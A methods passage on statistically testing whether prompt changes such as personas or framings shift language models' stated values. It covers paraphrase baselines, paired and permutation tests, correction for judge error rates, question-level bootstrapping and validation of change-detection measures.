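A score above the noise floor isn't enough to show that a specific change to the prompt, such as a persona, changed a model's values, because any edit might change the answers. *Compared to What?* demonstrates this problem with 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

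The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one question about medical care, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of a model's answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a paraphrase that rewrites the whole prompt could therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a long persona with a one-word paraphrase could suggest an effect that isn't there.

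The researchers compare the two edits with a paired test. If *d* measures how far the model's answers move, *x*ᵢ is the original prompt, *x*ᵢ′ the version with the edit of interest and *x*ᵢ″ the harmless paraphrase, then each question gives one difference:

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i') - d(x_i, x_i'') \qquad t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta / \sqrt{N}}$$

Here *Δ̄* is the average difference over *N* questions and *s*Δ is the standard deviation of those differences. A large positive *t* means the edit of interest changed the answers more than the paraphrase did. Pairing helps because models answer some questions with low confidence, and those answers change after almost any edit. Subtracting the paraphrase's effect on the same question removes much of this variation.

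The test works best when *d* compares answer probabilities, for example with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because a flip rate misses any shift that leaves the most likely answer unchanged. In simulations with a moderate effect, the test usually detected the effect when it used the divergence, but when it used the flip rate, its detection rate was barely higher than its false-alarm rate.

The same happened with real text. Swapping the gender in 1,724 biographies made Qwen3-8B slightly less likely to classify a woman as a professor rather than a nurse. The divergence detected this effect clearly, but the flip rate was only 0.3 points higher than with paraphrasing, and the difference was not significant.

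Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and the probability of the first token means little for a long answer. The evaluator can instead collect several answers to each prompt, code them by stance and use the share that takes each stance. To test this kind of data, the researchers drew ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, then shuffled the twenty answers between the two groups 10,000 times. If the real groups differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

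This shuffling test only checks whether an effect exceeds the noise floor. In a set of medical tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded it, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the paraphrase test being stricter.

To test whether a persona weakens a model's commitment to honesty, an evaluator needs three versions of every question:

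1. the original question
2. the question with a harmless addition, such as "You are replying to a message sent on a weekday."
3. the question with a persona of similar length, such as "You are replying for a company that sells used cars."

The claim that values changed requires the answers with the persona (version 3) to differ more from the original answers than the answers to the paraphrase (version 2) do. If they don't, the persona may still have an effect too small for the sample to reveal. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to detect.

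Some effects are far above the noise floor. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on decisions such as whether to have a medical treatment, describing the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. In a test of three models, answers to the two framings disagreed 34.3% of the time, while repeated answers to the same framing disagreed 7.1% of the time. The study doesn't report how much answers differ between harmless rewordings of one framing. But stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced disagreement between framings to 6.7%, which suggests that the framing caused most of the disagreement.

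Personas can have an even larger effect. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in models' self-report scores, the prompt design for 0.5%, and differences between repeated conversations for 6.8%. The personas differed in intensity by design, so the large share means that the models followed them. A persona that doesn't mention the value being tested could have a much smaller effect.

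### How the summary changes the result

Pairwise scores and agreement with the most common answer can differ for the same set of answers. If a model supports honesty under four of five wordings and opposes it under the fifth, 60% of the pairs agree, but 80% of the answers match the most common one.

Comparing each rewording only with the original prompt gives a third result, which depends on which prompt produced the odd answer. One of the four comparisons shows a change if it was a rewording, but all four do if it was the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduce this problem by using the most common of three answers to the original prompt as the reference.

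A fourth summary is the share of questions with at least one conflicting answer. It rises with the number of wordings, even if the model is no less stable. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of departing from the model's usual position, about 10% of questions will have at least one such answer when each is asked in five wordings, and about 33% when each is asked in twenty. Readers therefore can't directly compare this figure between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

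Evaluators should also average the pairs within each question before averaging over questions. Otherwise a question with ten answers contributes 45 pairs and counts 4.5 times as much as one with five answers, which contributes 10.

The kind of change matters as much as the number of changes. Across the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested for framing effects, the advice changed category in 32.4% of cases but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". It would be accurate to report that framing often changed how willing the models were to commit to a recommendation, but misleading to report that it reversed a third of their advice.

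### Correcting for the measure's errors

Even a fairly accurate measure can greatly overstate the number of changes if changes are rare. *Sensitivity* is the share of changed pairs that the measure flags, and *specificity* is the share of unchanged pairs that it does not flag. The table shows the expected results for a measure with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 if 5% of 1,000 pairs truly changed.

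| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The measure flags about 92 pairs, nearly twice the true number, and about half of them are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected rates are too high for rare events and too low for common ones. For this measure, false alarms and missed changes cancel out only if a third of the pairs changed.

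The true rate can be recovered with a formula from medical testing. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the observed rate *p* combines correct flags and false alarms. If *θ* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta) \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate of 5%, the result is negative and the evaluator should report it as 0. The formula corrects only the overall rate, so a person still has to read the flagged pairs to find out which ones really changed.

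The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand-labeled pairs, which adds uncertainty. With *n* pairs in the evaluation, *m*₁ hand-labeled changed pairs and *m*₀ hand-labeled unchanged ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

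With 100 hand-labeled changed pairs and 100 unchanged pairs, the 95% interval in the example runs from 0 to about 10%, so the data don't rule out that nothing changed. More than 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so labeling 900 unchanged pairs instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 2 to 8%. When changes are rare, evaluators need many examples of faithful rewordings as well as examples of changes.

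The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity are low. If both are 0.60, the correction divides by 0.2, which makes any error in the observed rate five times as large.

A comparison between groups can mislead when the measure's error rates differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers.

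The same could happen in a test of personas, because a persona can change a model's style. Suppose 5% of pairs truly changed in both conditions, but specificity was 0.95 for plain rewordings and 0.90 for persona pairs. The measure would flag 14% of the persona pairs. Correcting that figure with the specificity for plain rewordings would give 10.6%, so the persona would seem to double the rate of change. To avoid this, the evaluator should estimate error rates separately for each model and condition.

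### Resampling by question

Pairs from the same question aren't independent. If one of ten answers is unusual, it affects nine of the 45 pairs. Treating every pair as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

A *bootstrap* by question accounts for this:

1. Draw as many questions as the evaluation contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
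2. Keep all the answers and pairs that belong to each question drawn.
3. Recalculate the result, including any correction for errors.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Correlation between pairs from the same question can substantially increase the standard error. Suppose an evaluator compares 1,000 pairs, ten from each of 100 questions, and flags 9.25% of them. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If all ten pairs from a question always gave the same result, there would be only 100 separate observations, and the standard error would be 2.9 percentage points. Most evaluations fall between these extremes.

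*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used 200 groups of four research proposals, with six pairs in each group. Resampling whole groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions made standard errors up to three times as large.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines the bootstrap with the error correction. The paper used a classifier to find similar pairs among points made by different reviewers of the same scientific papers. On hand-labeled pairs, the classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. Each round of the bootstrap resampled the 82 papers and varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the classifier's error rates. An evaluator of stated values can do the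 same by resampling questions instead of papers.

### A validation routine

Before using a measure on real answers, an evaluator should test it on labeled pairs in four steps.

The evaluator needs a labeled sample of answers to test the measure. A random sample may contain almost no reversals, so the evaluator has to add some, along with examples of weaker wording, added exceptions and faithful rewordings. Catching every reversal in a small set is weak evidence, because a measure that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to about 14% of reversals in general.

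At least two people should label each pair independently, because their agreement shows which distinctions people can make reliably. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people sort models' free-form verdicts into five categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.57, but it rose to 0.76 when they only had to decide whether the narrator was to blame. If labelers can tell reversals from other changes but can't agree on weakenings, the evaluator shouldn't report a precise rate of weakening.

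The evaluator should split the sample into two parts by question, so that similar pairs don't end up in both, and use only one part to choose the threshold. Reusing a threshold from another study is risky because fixed cosine thresholds performed poorly in tests.

The best threshold depends on how the flagged pairs will be used. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold might lower sensitivity to 0.75 and raise specificity to 0.99. The measure would then flag 47 pairs instead of 92, and about 80% of them would be real changes, but it would miss 12 or 13 of the 50 changes instead of 5. The stricter threshold is better unless people will check every flagged pair.

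With the threshold fixed, the evaluator runs the measure on the rest of the sample, which should include answers from people or models that didn't write the first part, because a measure can overfit to one writer's habits. For example, Frias's formula combining cosine with word overlap fell to near chance on separately written text.

**Evaluators should report errors separately for each type of change**, because a measure's overall sensitivity depends on which changes the sample contains. If a measure catches 98% of reversals and 60% of weakenings, its sensitivity is 79% on a sample with equal numbers of each. If nine in ten real changes are weakenings, its sensitivity to real changes is only 64%, and using 79% in the correction would make the estimated rate of change about a fifth too low. Separate figures let the evaluator weight the types by how common they are in real answers, and let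 readers judge whether the measure can detect the change they care about.

After these checks, an evaluator could claim, for example, that the persona reversed the model's stated position in 12% of answer pairs (95% interval 8 to 16%), compared with 4% for harmless additions of the same length and 3% for repeated prompts. If the interval for the difference between the persona and the harmless additions included zero, the evaluator could say only that the test didn't show an effect of the persona.
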